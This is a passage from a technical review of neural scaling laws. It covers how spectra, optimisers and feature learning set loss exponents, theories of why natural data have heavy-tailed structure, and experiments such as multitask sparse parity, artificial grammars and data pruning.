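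With ν = 1.5 and κ = 0.5, the exponents are 1/3 for time and 1/2 for both size and data. The data exponent assumes that the model trains on the same examples until it can learn nothing more from them. In a single pass, the data exponent is 1/3, the same as for time. Repetition improves the exponent in this model because each example gives an equation that involves every direction. Hutter's learner with the same ν and κ gains nothing from repetition, since each of its examples involves only one item, so the spectrum alone does not determine the data exponent.

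If data are plentiful and the computing budget C is proportional to Nt, it is best to increase N as C^(1/(1+ν)) and t as C^(ν/(1+ν)). For ν = 1.5 the exponents are 0.4 and 0.6, the same as for skills with α = 1/2, and the loss falls as C^(-0.2). Spending the budget on many small models and averaging their predictions works less well, because averaging removes the random differences between the models but not the error from the directions that all of them miss.

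Bordelon and colleagues tested the theory on CIFAR-5M, a large set of small images, by training networks to distinguish living things from objects. The untrained network's kernel had ν ≈ 2.0 and κ ≈ 0.15. From these values, the theory predicts an exponent of 0.05 for compute, which the linearised networks matched closely. Ordinary networks, whose kernels changed during training, improved substantially faster.

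### Learning features

The gap between linearised and ordinary networks is the subject of *How Feature Learning Can Improve Neural Scaling Laws* (Bordelon, Atanasov and Pehlevan, 2024). The model in this work trains its features as well as the weights that combine them. Write β for κ/ν, the exponent under lazy training. A task is hard if β is below 1, which is the condition that made the ideal weights infinitely far away. On hard tasks, feature learning changes the exponent for training time from β to

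χ = 2β/(1 + β)

The derivation assumes that the loss falls as t^(−χ) and finds the value of χ that makes this assumption consistent. On a hard task, the weights keep growing as the model learns more directions, and larger weights produce larger changes in the features. The kernel therefore grows as t^(1−χ), which speeds up learning in every direction by the same factor. After a time t, the model has made as much progress as a lazy model would make in a time proportional to t^(2−χ), so its loss is proportional to t^(−β(2−χ)). Matching this to the assumed t^(−χ) gives χ = β(2 − χ), and therefore χ = 2β/(1 + β).

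For β = 1/3, the new exponent is 1/2, so halving the loss takes four times as much training instead of eight. The exponent nearly doubles when β is close to zero. When β is above 1, the ideal weights are a finite distance away, the kernel stops growing, and feature learning improves only the constant.

The exponent for model size remains κ, because N parameters still give access to only N mixtures of the original features. With ν = 1.5 and κ = 0.5, the exponents for time and size are both 1/2. It is therefore best to increase time and size in equal proportion, as Hoffmann and colleagues recommended for language models, although other values of ν and κ would give a different split.

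Bordelon and colleagues checked the formula on nonlinear networks. It accurately predicted the learning curves of four-layer networks fitting functions on a circle and of networks trained on a million synthetic digits. On CIFAR-5M, the loss followed the prediction at first and later fell faster, so real networks can change their features in ways the model does not include.

Feature learning does not always raise the exponent. *Neural Quadratic Forms* (Ziyin, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studies networks that start with very small weights. In a solvable case, the features evolve independently, and each stays near zero for a long time before growing abruptly. If the features' growth rates fall as k^(-u) and their contributions to the loss fall as k^(-v), the loss falls with exponent (v − 1)/u. A feature's growth rate depends on both its variance and its correlation with the target. In the example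 with ν = 1.5 and κ = 0.5, both u and v are 1.5, so the exponent is 1/3, the same as under lazy training. The improvement to 1/2 in the model of Bordelon and colleagues comes from growth that all directions share.

### Sign-based gradient descent

Kunstner and Bach analysed sign descent without batch noise. This method uses only the sign of each gradient, and with small batches it is called SignSGD. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When and How SignSGD Outperforms SGD*, show that SignSGD adapts to the spectrum because of batch noise.

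Suppose the average gradient for some parameter is g, and the noise has a much larger standard deviation σ. A single measured gradient is then positive about as often as negative, and its average sign is about 0.8 g/σ. The method therefore divides each average gradient by its noise level. If σ is proportional to √λ, a direction that would decay at rate λ under SGD instead decays at a rate proportional to √λ. This halves ν, so the signal falls as t^(-2κ/ν) instead of t^(-κ/ν).

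The disadvantage is that the effects of noise last longer. They fade with exponent 2 − 2/ν under SignSGD and 2 − 1/ν under SGD. This matters because Wang, Li and colleagues assume that the labels themselves are noisy, so the batch noise does not vanish as the model improves. With the best learning-rate schedule and D training examples, the reducible loss falls with exponents of

- min(κ/ν, κ/(κ + 1)) for SGD,
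- min(2κ/ν, κ/(κ + 1)) for SignSGD.

SignSGD therefore has a better data exponent than SGD only if κ < ν − 1. For Zipf-like skills, κ = ν − 1, so the two methods have the same exponent. For example, both exponents are 1/3 when ν = 1.5 and κ = 0.5. SignSGD can still finish in fewer steps because it tolerates larger batches. In this example, the number of updates grows as √D for SignSGD and as D for SGD.

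The proof assumes that each parameter corresponds to one eigenvector and that the noise is largest in the directions with the largest eigenvalues. When Wang, Li and colleagues violated either assumption in practice, by rotating the features or making the noise equal in all directions, SignSGD lost much of its advantage.

Evidence from other optimisers also suggests that the learner can affect the exponent, at least in simple models. In *On the Optimizer Dependence of Neural Scaling Laws*, Ramani and Jain (2026) studied random-feature regression with eigenvalues falling roughly as 1/n. They measured a model-size exponent of 0.12 for gradient descent and 0.31 for natural gradient, which rescales each step to compensate for differences in curvature. *A Solvable Model of Adaptive Learning Rate Rescaling* (2026) considers a simpler change, fixing the length of every step. The effective learning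 rate then grows as the gradient shrinks, which can speed up the slow directions but may also destabilise training.

### What comes from the data and what from the learner

The table applies the formulas to three pairs of ν and κ. Each entry is an exponent for training time, or equivalently for data in a single pass with a fixed batch size.

| Learner | Example: ν = 1.5, κ = 0.5 | MNIST: ν = 1.35, κ = 0.34 | CIFAR-5M: ν = 2.0, κ = 0.15 |
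|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent, fixed features | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.075 |
| Scheduled momentum, no batch noise | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.15 |
| Infinite-memory SGD (Yarotsky) | 0.50 | 0.34 | 0.15 |
| Feature learning (Bordelon and colleagues) | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.14 |
| SignSGD with noisy labels (Wang, Li and colleagues) | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.13 |

Changing the learner at most doubles the exponent, while moving from the first column to the last divides it by 2.5 to 4.5. But the columns reflect the network's features as well as the data, because ν and κ depend on both. Bordelon and colleagues separated the two influences for functions on a circle. If the target's wave of frequency k has amplitude k^(-q), then κ is 2q − 1, which depends only on the target. The activation function, which each unit applies to its input, sets ν. Since ν is 2 for ReLU and 4 for squared ReLU, switching from ReLU to squared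 ReLU halves κ/ν for the same target.

In other settings ν does come from the data. *Power-Law Spectrum of the Random Feature Model* (2026) proves that the spectrum of a layer of random nonlinear features has exactly the same exponent as its input's covariance matrix. A power-law spectrum in a network can therefore come from structured inputs or, as with the Gaussian clusters, from the network's own kinks, and we cannot tell which by measuring the kernel's spectrum.

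### How far linear models are from language models

The equation dδ/dt = −λδ does not describe language models, because they minimise cross-entropy over softmax probabilities rather than squared error. The error in each direction also decays exponentially from the start, without the initial plateau that *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning* reports for token losses. The delayed switching in the model of Ziyin and colleagues is closer to this pattern, but their theory covers only training time, not model size or data.

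It is also uncertain whether a better optimiser changes a language model's scaling exponent. *Towards Robust Scaling Laws for Optimizers* (2026) derives a different exponent for each optimiser in the linear theory, but its empirical law uses one shared exponent and a separate coefficient for each optimiser. Ramani and Jain note recent evidence that the advantage of advanced optimisers may shrink as language models grow.

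Wang, Li and colleagues made the most direct comparison, using a language model with about 0.1 billion parameters and 10 billion training tokens. They fitted their formula to runs with two learning-rate schedules, and it accurately predicted the loss under a third schedule. Fits to runs with batch sizes of 64 and 128 also predicted the loss at 256. However, they fitted seven constants to the loss curves, including both exponents. The experiment therefore supports the division into signal and noise but does not test whether a measured spectrum would have predicted the exponents.

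## Arguments for why natural data have a heavy tail

The derivations for skills and for spectra assume a heavy tail of rare or slowly learned components, but they don't explain why text or images have one. Several theorists have tried to explain the tail by how natural data arise.

The rate distribution determines how heavy the tail must be. If U(r) is proportional to r^b, each tenfold band of decay rates holds 10^(-b) times as much weight as the band above it. For b = 1/3, this ratio is 46%. A complete explanation would show why the ratio is the same for every band and why it has this value.

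### Trees of categories

Many things belong to nested categories. For example, terriers are dogs and dogs are mammals. Suppose that each category splits into m equally frequent children. Each level then has m times as many categories as the level above, each 1/m as frequent, so every level has the same total frequency. With m = 10, the first level has ten categories that each cover 10% of the data, and the sixth has a million that each cover a millionth. When categories from all levels are ranked together, a category's frequency is roughly proportional to 1/rank, which is Zipf's original law (α = 0).

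How quickly a model improves depends on how much learning each level reduces its loss. Let ρ be the total reduction in loss available at one level divided by that available at the level above. The table shows a model learning a six-level tree from the top down, with m = 10. Each level takes ten times as much data as the one above because its categories are ten times rarer.

| Levels learned | Data needed | Loss left, ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.46 | ρ = 1 | ρ = 2 |
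|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10% | 46% | 83% | 98% |
| 2 | 10 | 1% | 21% | 67% | 95% |
| 3 | 100 | 0.1% | 9% | 50% | 89% |
| 4 | 1,000 | 0.01% | 3.7% | 33% | 76% |
| 5 | 10,000 | 0.001% | 1.2% | 17% | 51% |

When ρ is below one, the loss follows a power law with exponent b = ln(1/ρ)/ln m until the model nears the bottom of the tree. With m = 10, the exponent is 1 for ρ = 0.1 and about 1/3 for ρ = 0.46. When ρ equals one, learning each level reduces the loss by the same amount, so the loss does not follow a power law. The same happens with word frequencies proportional to 1/i. When ρ is above one, most of the learnable structure is at the bottom of the tree, and the data look like noise to any model that cannot reach it.

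Informal versions of this argument sometimes require a ratio close to one, but the calculation only requires ρ and m to be constant. A ratio well below one gives a steeper power law. The argument does not show that ρ and m are constant in nature. This assumption is only plausible, because finer distinctions seem to continue without end.

If every category takes up the same number of parameters, the exponent for model size equals the exponent for data. The corrected Chinchilla exponents are nearly equal, so they fit this tree better than they fit the basic quantization model. This is weak evidence for the tree, since ρ is a free constant.

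*Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law* gives an older example of the same mathematics. Someone types at random, and a word ends whenever they hit the space bar. The possible words form a tree in which each level adds a letter. Each level has 26 times as many words as the last and 1 − q times the total frequency, where q is the probability of a space. If all 27 keys are equally likely, word frequency falls as rank to the power −1.01.

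Newman doubts that this explains real words. Languages use few of the possible strings of letters, and the number of distinct words in *Moby Dick* does not grow exponentially with word length. It does grow exponentially with a word's information content, which is proportional to −log of the word's frequency, but this growth is Zipf's law in another form and still needs to be explained.

### Mixing over hidden variables

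Aitchison, Corradi and Latham (2016), in *Zipf's Law Arises Naturally When There Are Underlying, Unobserved Variables*, derive Zipf's law without a tree. They define the energy of an observation as E = −ln p, where p is its probability, so rare observations have high energy. An observation with energy E has probability e^(-E). A narrow band of energies with total probability q(E) dE must therefore contain e^E q(E) dE different observations. Adding up the bands gives the rank R of an observation with energy E:

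ln R(E) = E + ln S(E)

Here S is a smoothed version of q. If S is constant, rank is proportional to 1/p, which is Zipf's law. For example, suppose a random word of text is equally likely to come from each of four tenfold frequency bands between one in a hundred and one in a million. If the probability is also spread evenly within each band, the bands contain about 100, 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 different words.

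Simple sources produce a narrower spread of energies. If a coin lands heads 90% of the time, the energies of sequences of 1,000 flips typically differ from their average by only about 6%. But if each sequence comes from a coin with a different bias, the energies vary much more. The bias is a hidden variable, and mixing many narrow distributions with different centres produces a broad one.

For words, Aitchison and colleagues use the part of speech as the hidden variable. Conjunctions are few and common, while nouns are many and mostly rare. Words within a single part of speech, except perhaps verbs, do not follow Zipf's law, but all words together do. The part of speech accounts for 58% of the variance in energy.

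The derivation requires a broad spread of energies, but the spread need not be perfectly even. A sharp spike in the distribution has little effect on Zipf's law, but a wide gap makes it fail. Whether a given hidden variable provides the spread has to be tested on data. In 12 of 14 sets of zebrafish antibody sequences, sequence length explained less than half of the variance, and Zipf's law held even among sequences of the same length.

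The reason parts of speech differ so much in frequency is still speculative. Aitchison and colleagues suggest that grammatical words fit into almost any sentence, while a noun fits only sentences about its object. Their mechanism also gives every band of frequencies about the same weight, so it explains why the tail is long but not why each band should have only 46% of the weight of the one before.

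### Zipf's law with little to learn

The mixture of coins shows a gap in this argument. Its sequences follow Zipf's law, but the only thing to learn about each sequence is one number, the bias of its coin. Once a learner has estimated the bias, more flips hardly help. The random typist has the same problem, since 26 probabilities describe the whole process (the 27th follows from the others).

Bialek, Nemenman and Tishby, in *Predictability, complexity and learning*, measure what there is to learn from a sequence by its predictive information. This is the mutual information between the sequence's past and future, or how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. As the number of observations N increases, predictive information can stay finite, grow logarithmically or grow as a power of N. For a source with K unknown parameters, it grows as (K/2) log₂ N bits. An ideal learner's excess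 loss is the derivative of predictive information with respect to N, which here is K/(2N ln 2) bits per observation.

With K = 26, an ideal learner's excess loss on the typist's output is about 0.019 bits per keystroke after a thousand keystrokes and 0.00002 after a million. A learner that memorised whole words would keep meeting new ones, and its error would fall with an exponent of only about 0.01. Both learners see the same word frequencies, so those frequencies alone cannot determine the learning curve.

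A slower power law requires a stronger condition: the predictive information must itself grow as a power law, N^γ, with γ between 0 and 1. The excess loss then falls with exponent b = 1 − γ, so b = 1/3 requires γ = 2/3. Bialek and colleagues illustrated the difference with three simulated chains of a billion binary units. In the first, each unit interacted with its neighbours at a fixed strength. In the second, the strength changed every 400,000 units, and in the third, distant units interacted as well. Total entropy grew almost linearly with sequence length in all three. The remainder after subtracting the linear part was constant in the first chain, grew logarithmically in the second and grew as a power law in the third.

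Assuming that predictive information grows as a power law comes close to assuming the conclusion, because for an ideal learner this is equivalent to a power law in the loss. The arguments that natural data meet this condition show only that it is plausible. One is that a single source can have structure at many scales, as a novel has spelling, grammar and plot. Another is that pooling unrelated sources, such as recipes and court judgments, keeps adding new regularities. This second argument still holds if some of the pooled data are poor, because pure noise only raises the irreducible loss and a model soon finishes learning the easy material.

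However, pooling a fixed number of simple sources does not meet the condition in the long run, because it only makes K larger. If K is far beyond what a model can learn, the world may still appear to have infinitely many parameters. Bialek and colleagues think this regime may be important in real learning tasks, and they see hints that language belongs to the power-law class.

### Dębowski's chain from Zipf's law to prediction error

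The chain of laws that Dębowski uses to connect Zipf's law to the loss has three steps, each with its own assumptions.

1. Zipf's law leads to Heaps' law for vocabulary growth. The source must be stationary, meaning that its statistics do not change over time, and there must be a limit on how strongly an item's appearance raises the chance of its return. The limit can be loose enough to allow for the clustering of words in real text, but the result is then weaker.
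2. Heaps' law leads to Hilberg's hypothesis, that the entropy of t tokens contains a part that grows as t^β, in addition to the part proportional to t. This step assumes a Santa Fe process, in which every token names an item and states a fact about it. The facts are independent of the order in which the text mentions them, and each adds at least a fixed amount of information that the earlier ones do not contain.
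3. Hilberg's hypothesis leads to a lower bound on the loss. With enough parameters, and within limits on computing power and on the length of the test text, no model trained on t tokens can have an excess loss that falls faster than t^(-(1-β)).

The argument stops applying to the random typist at the second step. The typist's vocabulary keeps growing, but a new word reveals no lasting fact, so the extra part of the entropy does not grow as a power law. In a Santa Fe process with independently chosen items, β equals 1/(1+α), and the bound has exponent α/(1+α), the same as Hutter's learner.

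Dębowski proves all three steps, but the Santa Fe process is an idealisation of language, and it remains an open question why Hilberg's hypothesis should hold for real text. The last step also only limits how fast a model can learn, and a model may learn more slowly than that.

The bound appears to conflict with measured exponents. Estimates from a text-compression program put β at about 0.8, which limits the exponent to 0.2 for data and 0.25 for parameters. The corrected Chinchilla exponents are higher than both limits, and their data exponent of 0.37 would require β to be at most 0.63. The estimate of β is a likely source of the conflict, because a compression program misses regularities that a language model can find.

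### Brill's percolation model

Percolation theory, a branch of physics, studies the clusters that form when neighbouring points on a grid link up at random. Brill (2025), in *Representation Learning on a Random Lattice*, treats every possible input as a point on a grid with many dimensions. Two neighbours are linked if the same rule gives the right answer for both. The model makes two main assumptions:

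- The task is a collection of different behaviours, such as writing code and playing chess, so no single rule covers all inputs.
- The input format has no relation to the structure of the task, so the links can be treated as random.

The sizes of the clusters depend on the fraction p of neighbours that are linked. All clusters are finite below a critical value p_c, while above it one cluster spans the grid and contains most of the data. At p_c, in six or more dimensions, the number of clusters of size s falls as s^(-5/2), and each cluster is a fractal of dimension 4. These are standard results of percolation theory.

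According to *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution*, the two sides of the threshold correspond to two existing theories of scaling. Near or below p_c, each cluster is a separate subtask, like a skill in the quantization model. Above p_c, the data form a single manifold, a continuous surface in the input space. A larger model approximates the target function on this surface in smaller pieces, and its loss falls as N^(-c/D), where D is the dimension of the surface and c is about 4 for ReLU networks. If D is 40, the loss falls as N^(-0.1).

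At the threshold, the same work derives α = 1, and therefore a data exponent of 1/2. This derivation appears to be mistaken because it ranks clusters by the share of grid points in clusters of at least size s, which falls as s^(-1/2). A cluster's rank should be the number of clusters at least as large, which falls as s^(-3/2). Cluster size then falls with rank k as k^(-2/3), not k^(-2). Each band of clusters holds about 3.2 times as many data points as the band of clusters ten times larger, which resembles a tree with a ratio above one.

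The simulations do not settle whether natural data have a heavy tail. A nearest-neighbour model matched the predicted curves across 50 random datasets, but each simulated cluster grew from a random starting point. This method selects clusters in proportion to their size, which builds in the k^(-2) ranking. *Critical Percolation as a Synthetic Data Model for Interpretability* (Brill and Carlson, 2026) later used a generator that correctly reproduces the s^(-5/2) distribution by giving each new data point a one-in-three chance of starting a new cluster. A third of new points would then belong to unseen clusters, however much data a model had already been trained on.

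The model does not explain why p should be close to p_c either. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* suggests that people select datasets that are feasible to learn. Far below the threshold, a trained model could only memorise the data, and far above it, the target would depend on too many dimensions. This is a plausible reason why datasets would avoid the extremes, but it does not show that real data are close to the threshold.

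Brill also observes that large clusters contain smaller ones, so the features of the data form a tree. Brill and Carlson construct this tree by adding the links of a cluster in random order and recording each merger. The resulting tree splits very unevenly. In a cluster of 200,000 points, a typical point is about 560 mergers below the top, compared with about 18 in a balanced binary tree. A natural hierarchy therefore need not have the constant branching that the tree argument assumes.

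### Hierarchies of parts

Brill and Carlson's tree sorts whole data points into classes and does not describe how features combine. Language also has a hierarchy of parts, in which words form phrases and phrases form sentences. *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features* (Cagnetta, Kang and Wyart, 2025) studies artificial grammars that generate data through several levels of rules whose frequencies follow a power law.

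These frequencies determine the exponent of the learning curve for classification, but for next-token prediction they affect only the curve's local details, not its large-scale exponent. So even if the building blocks of language have a heavy tail, the tail's steepness may not set the exponent for a language model. The result covers only one family of grammars, but it contradicts the rule b = α/(1+α) for next-token prediction, the task on which developers train language models.

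## Experiments that set the frequency distribution by hand

Researchers can test the Zipf account on artificial data, where they choose the skills and their frequencies. If a network's loss follows a power law and the exponent changes with the chosen frequencies as predicted, Zipf-like frequencies are sufficient to produce a scaling law. Such a result can't show that text or images work the same way, because the experimenter built the structure into the data.

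### Multitask sparse parity

Michaud and colleagues tested the quantization model on a task called multitask sparse parity. In their main experiment, each input is a string of 500 control bits followed by 100 random task bits. Exactly one control bit is 1, and its position determines which of 500 subtasks applies. Each subtask has a hidden subset of three task bits, and the correct answer is their parity, which is 1 if an odd number of them are 1 and 0 otherwise. If the subset for a subtask is task bits 7, 31 and 90, the network must learn to use those three and ignore the other 97.

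Parity is difficult to learn gradually. Any two of the three bits carry no information about the answer, so a network that relies on only two does no better than guessing. There are 161,700 ways to choose three bits from 100.

The frequency of subtask i was proportional to i^(-1.4), so α was 0.4. The most common subtask made up about 35% of the examples and the rarest about one in 17,000. Michaud and colleagues trained networks with a single hidden layer of 10 to 500 units, using 20,000 new examples at each of 200,000 steps. To study dataset size separately, they also trained a large network repeatedly on fixed sets of 10,000 to 5 million examples.

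The average loss followed a power law in model size, training steps and data. The loss on each subtask stayed flat and then dropped steeply, generally earlier for more common subtasks. The results for model size were noisier than those for data, possibly because the random starting weights influenced which subtasks a network learned.

The measured exponents matched the theory less well. For training steps, the predicted exponent was 0.29 and the measured one was about 0.45. One reason is that learning time grew as p^(-0.81) instead of p^(-1). Correcting for this raises the prediction to 0.35, which explains less than half the gap.

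The finite number of subtasks probably explains much of the rest. With infinitely many subtasks, the total frequency of the unlearned ones would fall with an exponent of about 0.4 as the number of learned subtasks grows. With only 500, the exponent is about 0.61 between the 10th subtask and the 100th, because there are no subtasks beyond rank 500 to add to the total.

Other values of α also produced power laws, but with exponents somewhat different from those predicted. The exponent for model size was lower than predicted when α was small and higher when α was large. For small α, the data exponent was higher than predicted, although the number of learned subtasks grew roughly as D^(1/(1+α)), as predicted. Michaud and colleagues suspect that they stopped training before the networks had learned some of the subtasks. The experiment is therefore good evidence for the mechanism but weaker evidence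 for the exact relation between frequencies and exponents.

### Predicting when each skill appears

Nam, Fonseca and colleagues (2024), in *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws*, derive a formula for the learning curve of each skill. Their model has the correct parity functions built in and only has to learn how strongly to use them. The strength of skill k is a product of two parameters, R_k = a_k b_k, and training raises it from near zero to a target S. The gradient for each parameter is proportional to the other parameter, so growth starts slowly, speeds up and then levels off in a sigmoid:

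R_k(T)/S = 1 / (1 + (S/R_k(0) − 1) exp(−2ηB² p_k S T))

Here T is the number of steps, η is the learning rate and p_k is the frequency of the skill. The constant B slows the model down to account for the time a real network takes to find the relevant bits.

Nam and colleagues trained a network on one skill and found that B² = 1/22 fitted its curve. With the same value, the formula predicted when each of five skills would appear in a network trained on all five. With α = 0.6, the fifth skill is 13 times rarer than the first, so it should take 13 times as long to appear.

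They also fitted one constant for data and one for model size, again using a single skill. To learn a skill, a network needed about 800 examples of it and four hidden units. The most common of the five skills makes up 59% of the data, so the network should learn it from about 1,350 examples in total, while the least common requires about 17,700. These predictions also held for the five-skill network. In a small transformer with α = 0.9, the time skill k took to appear grew as k^(1+α), as expected.

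The formula predicts the start of learning better than its end, because several hidden units contribute to each skill in a real network and the slower ones delay the final improvement. The results for model size varied considerably between runs, since some small networks learned a rare skill and missed a more common one. Five skills are too few to produce a power law. Nam and colleagues' scaling curves come from simulations of their solvable model, in which skills cannot interfere with one another.

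*Emergence and scaling laws in SGD learning of shallow neural networks* (Ren, Nichani and colleagues, 2025) partly fills this gap with a proof. The proof covers a two-layer network that learns a sum of many components, where component p has strength p^(-β). It shows that the components interfere with one another very little during training. The network learns component p abruptly, at a time proportional to p^β, and the total squared error falls as t^(-(2β − 1)/β), or t^(-1/3) for β = 0.6. Every component contributes to every example, so the power law is in the components' strengths, not their frequencies.

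### How a finite list bends the power law

Nam and colleagues also calculated how a finite number of skills changes the loss curve. Let L_C be the loss that the missing skills beyond the end of the list would have contributed. Before the network reaches the rarest skills, the sum L + L_C follows the power law, and L alone does not. The local exponent of L is therefore

(α/(1+α)) (1 + L_C/L)

This effect grows as the loss falls. An irreducible loss flattens the curve instead, so the two effects may partly cancel and make the curve look straighter than it should.

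The effect is large when α is small. With α = 0.1 and 50,000 skills, L_C is 47% of the initial loss. The formula for an infinite list predicts an exponent of 0.09, but the local exponent is already 0.18 when the loss has halved. In a simulation with these values, the loss bent away from the simple power law and followed the corrected formula much more closely.

### Skills that depend on one another

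The subtasks in multitask sparse parity are independent, but when skills build on one another, having the prerequisites in the data can matter more than how often a skill appears. In *On the creation of narrow AI*, Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025) trained networks on four parities of four bits each and on a composite task, the parity of all 16 bits. When each task made up a fifth of the data, 27 of 40 networks learned the composite task within two billion examples. When the composite task made up all of the data, none of 40 did. These networks failed even though the composite task was five times as common, because they no longer saw its simpler parts.

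*Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) describes a similar delay. A network had to learn two parities and a third task that combined them, and it began to improve on the third only after mastering the other two. In both experiments, the rule that learning time is proportional to 1/p fails for the composite skill. The scaling exponent changes only if such delays grow with rank, like the difficulty d in the formula b = (α + s)/(1 + α + d).

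A larger study, *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat, September 2026), introduced hierarchical sparse parity, in which tasks form trees. The task at the root of each tree is an ordinary parity. Every other task combines its own parity with the answer to its parent task using NAND, which gives 0 only if both inputs are 1.

The study began with a control that had no hierarchy, 64 two-bit parities with frequencies proportional to 1/rank. The fall in the average loss was 22.6 times broader than the median fall for a single task. Sudden improvements can therefore add up to a smooth curve, but 1/rank frequencies do not make that curve a power law. More frequent tasks tended to be learned earlier. The rank correlation between frequency and learning time was −0.80, and it was between −0.63 and −0.77 in four repeats.

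A second experiment combined pairs of parities with NAND, and the loss on one task fell in two stages. If a network has learned only one of the two inputs, that input is 0 half the time, which makes the answer 1, and otherwise the answer is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The best possible average loss is therefore half a bit. The loss stayed near that level after the network learned the first input at around step 750, and fell towards zero only when it learned the second, more than 10,000 steps later. Minniti and colleagues showed this for one task in a single run. Tokens in real text whose loss improves at several scales could be following the same pattern with more stages.

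However, a network does not always learn parent tasks before their children. When child tasks were 1.1 times as common as their parents, the network learned the parent first in all 96 pairs. When they were five times as common, it learned the child first in 73 of the 96, apparently by finding a direct solution. In a deeper hierarchy of 60 tasks, learning time scaled as p^(-0.98), and each extra level added about 14%. Frequency therefore mattered much more than depth in these trees, unlike in the 16-bit parity experiment.

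Minniti and colleagues then chose frequencies that should produce three different values of α. They varied the width of networks trained on 504 tasks to measure the exponent for model size. To measure the data exponent, they trained one wide network on 4,088 tasks for each α. The last two columns of the table come from separate fits to the earlier and later halves of the same data curve.

| Planted α | Size exponent: predicted / fitted | Data exponent: predicted / fitted | Earlier half | Later half |
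|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.20 / 0.20 | 0.17 / 0.18 | 0.19 | 0.11 |
| 0.25 | 0.25 / 0.26 | 0.20 / 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.15 |
| 0.34 | 0.34 / 0.32 | 0.25 / 0.29 | 0.43 | 0.12 |

The size exponents agree well with the theory, although some networks became unstable late in training and Minniti and colleagues had to use earlier checkpoints for them. The data exponents are much less convincing because they change by a factor of up to 3.7 between the two halves and no longer rise consistently with α in the later half. Each half covers only about a doubling of the data, so the overall fit may be averaging over a curve that is not a power law.

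### Artificial grammars

The planted frequencies influence the exponent in the parity experiments, but Cagnetta and colleagues found a case in which they do not. Their artificial grammars generate each sequence from a label at the top of a tree. The label expands into s symbols, each of those expands into s more, and after L levels the symbols are the network's input tokens. Every level has a vocabulary of v symbols, and each symbol can expand in m ways, called production rules. At one level, the probability of the rule at rank k is proportional to k^(-(1+a)). At all other levels, the rules are equally likely.

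The first task is classification, in which a network sees the tokens and must identify the label. If all rules are equally likely, the error falls in a single sigmoid drop after about v m^L training examples. If the rules at the bottom level are Zipf-like, the error after P examples is approximately

s^(L-1) (P / (v m^(L-1)))^(-a/(1+a))

once P is much larger than v m^(L-1). The exponent is the same as for Hutter's memorising learner, but the network is not memorising, since a long sequence almost never occurs twice. The hierarchy determines how much data the network needs before the power law begins. With v = m = 25, the threshold is 625 examples for two levels and about 390,000 for four. Cagnetta and colleagues confirmed the formula with convolutional networks for several values of a and m.

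The second task is to predict the last token from the earlier ones. Here the loss follows a power law even if all rules are equally likely. A network with more data can detect weaker correlations between more distant tokens, which allow it to reconstruct another level of the tree. Each level requires m² times as much data and divides the remaining reducible loss by v^(s-1)/m. The data exponent is therefore

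b = ln(v^(s-1)/m) / (2 ln m)

In the main experiment, s = 2, v = 32 and m = 8. Each level takes 64 times as much data as the one before and divides the reducible loss by four, so b = 1/3. The Zipf exponent a does not appear in the formula. Transformers trained on these grammars had losses that fell at about this rate for every value of a tested, even when each symbol at the Zipf-like level had only one possible expansion.

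The Zipf tail still affects the first stage of learning, when a network memorises short groups of tokens. When a one-layer transformer was trained on a grammar with a single level, its loss approached the minimum as P^(-a/(1+a)). In deeper grammars, this power law describes only one part of a longer curve.

This limits the Zipf account of language models, which also learn by next-token prediction. An exponent of 1/3 could come from skills with α = 1/2 or from a hierarchy in which 64 times as much data divides the reducible loss by four.

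However, the experiment may understate the effect of the tail. With eight rules and a = 1, the most common rule is 64 times as frequent as the rarest, so the delay in learning rare rules is about the same as the gap between one level and the next. A much longer list of rules could affect the curve over a wider range. Cagnetta and colleagues conjecture that the result would be the same if the rules were Zipf-like at every level.

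### Data pruning

Developers can also change the frequencies in natural data by pruning, which means discarding the least useful examples before training. If a power law arises because common material recurs many times before something rare appears, pruning should make the power law steeper.

For Hutter's memorising learner, perfect pruning would keep one example of each distinct item. A dataset of n examples contains about n^(1/(1+α)) distinct items, so the error falls as n^(-α/(1+α)) in the original dataset size but as K^(-α) in the number K of examples kept. With α = 1/2, the exponent rises from 1/3 to 1/2. The error cannot fall exponentially because the learner still needs a separate example of every rare item.

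Sorscher, Geirhos and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond neural scaling laws*, found that a larger improvement is possible for a perceptron, a simple classifier that separates two classes with a flat boundary. Its error normally falls as 1/P, where P is the number of training examples, because most new examples lie far from the boundary and add little information. Keeping only a fixed fraction of the examples, those closest to the boundary, helps at first, but the error then returns to the 1/P law. If the developer keeps a smaller fraction as the original dataset grows, the error can fall at least exponentially in the number of examples kept. This reduces the amount of training data, but the developer must still collect the larger dataset.

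This requires an accurate way of scoring examples. In the theory, a preliminary model scores the examples by their distance from its own boundary. If that boundary is 10 degrees away from the true one, keeping less than 24% of a large dataset brings no further benefit, and the power law returns. With an error of 20 degrees, the limit is 46%.

Sorscher and colleagues tested the theory on three image datasets, SVHN, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. In all three, error fell faster than the original power law when they pruned larger datasets more heavily. These datasets are probably too small to distinguish an exponential from a steeper power law. The results show that the original exponent depended on how the data were sampled, but they don't show that a Zipf-like tail caused it, because the perceptron benefits from pruning even though it has no list of rare skills to learn.

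A fixed rule does not improve the exponent because keeping a fraction f of the data makes any remaining skill at most 1/f times as common, and a bounded factor can only shift the loss curve. Zhang and Du (2025) extend this argument to the spectrum in *Data Curation Through the Lens of Spectral Dynamics*. They state that a fixed rule leaves the spectral exponent unchanged, but their sketched proof shows only that the exponent cannot improve. Discarding rare examples could make it worse. They also consider an ideal rule that constantly removes whatever the model has already learned. For ν = 1.5 and κ = 0.5, this rule would raise the loss exponent from 1/3 to 1/2, the same improvement as for the memorising learner. No practical method can do this exactly, because it would require knowing perfectly what the model has learned at each moment.

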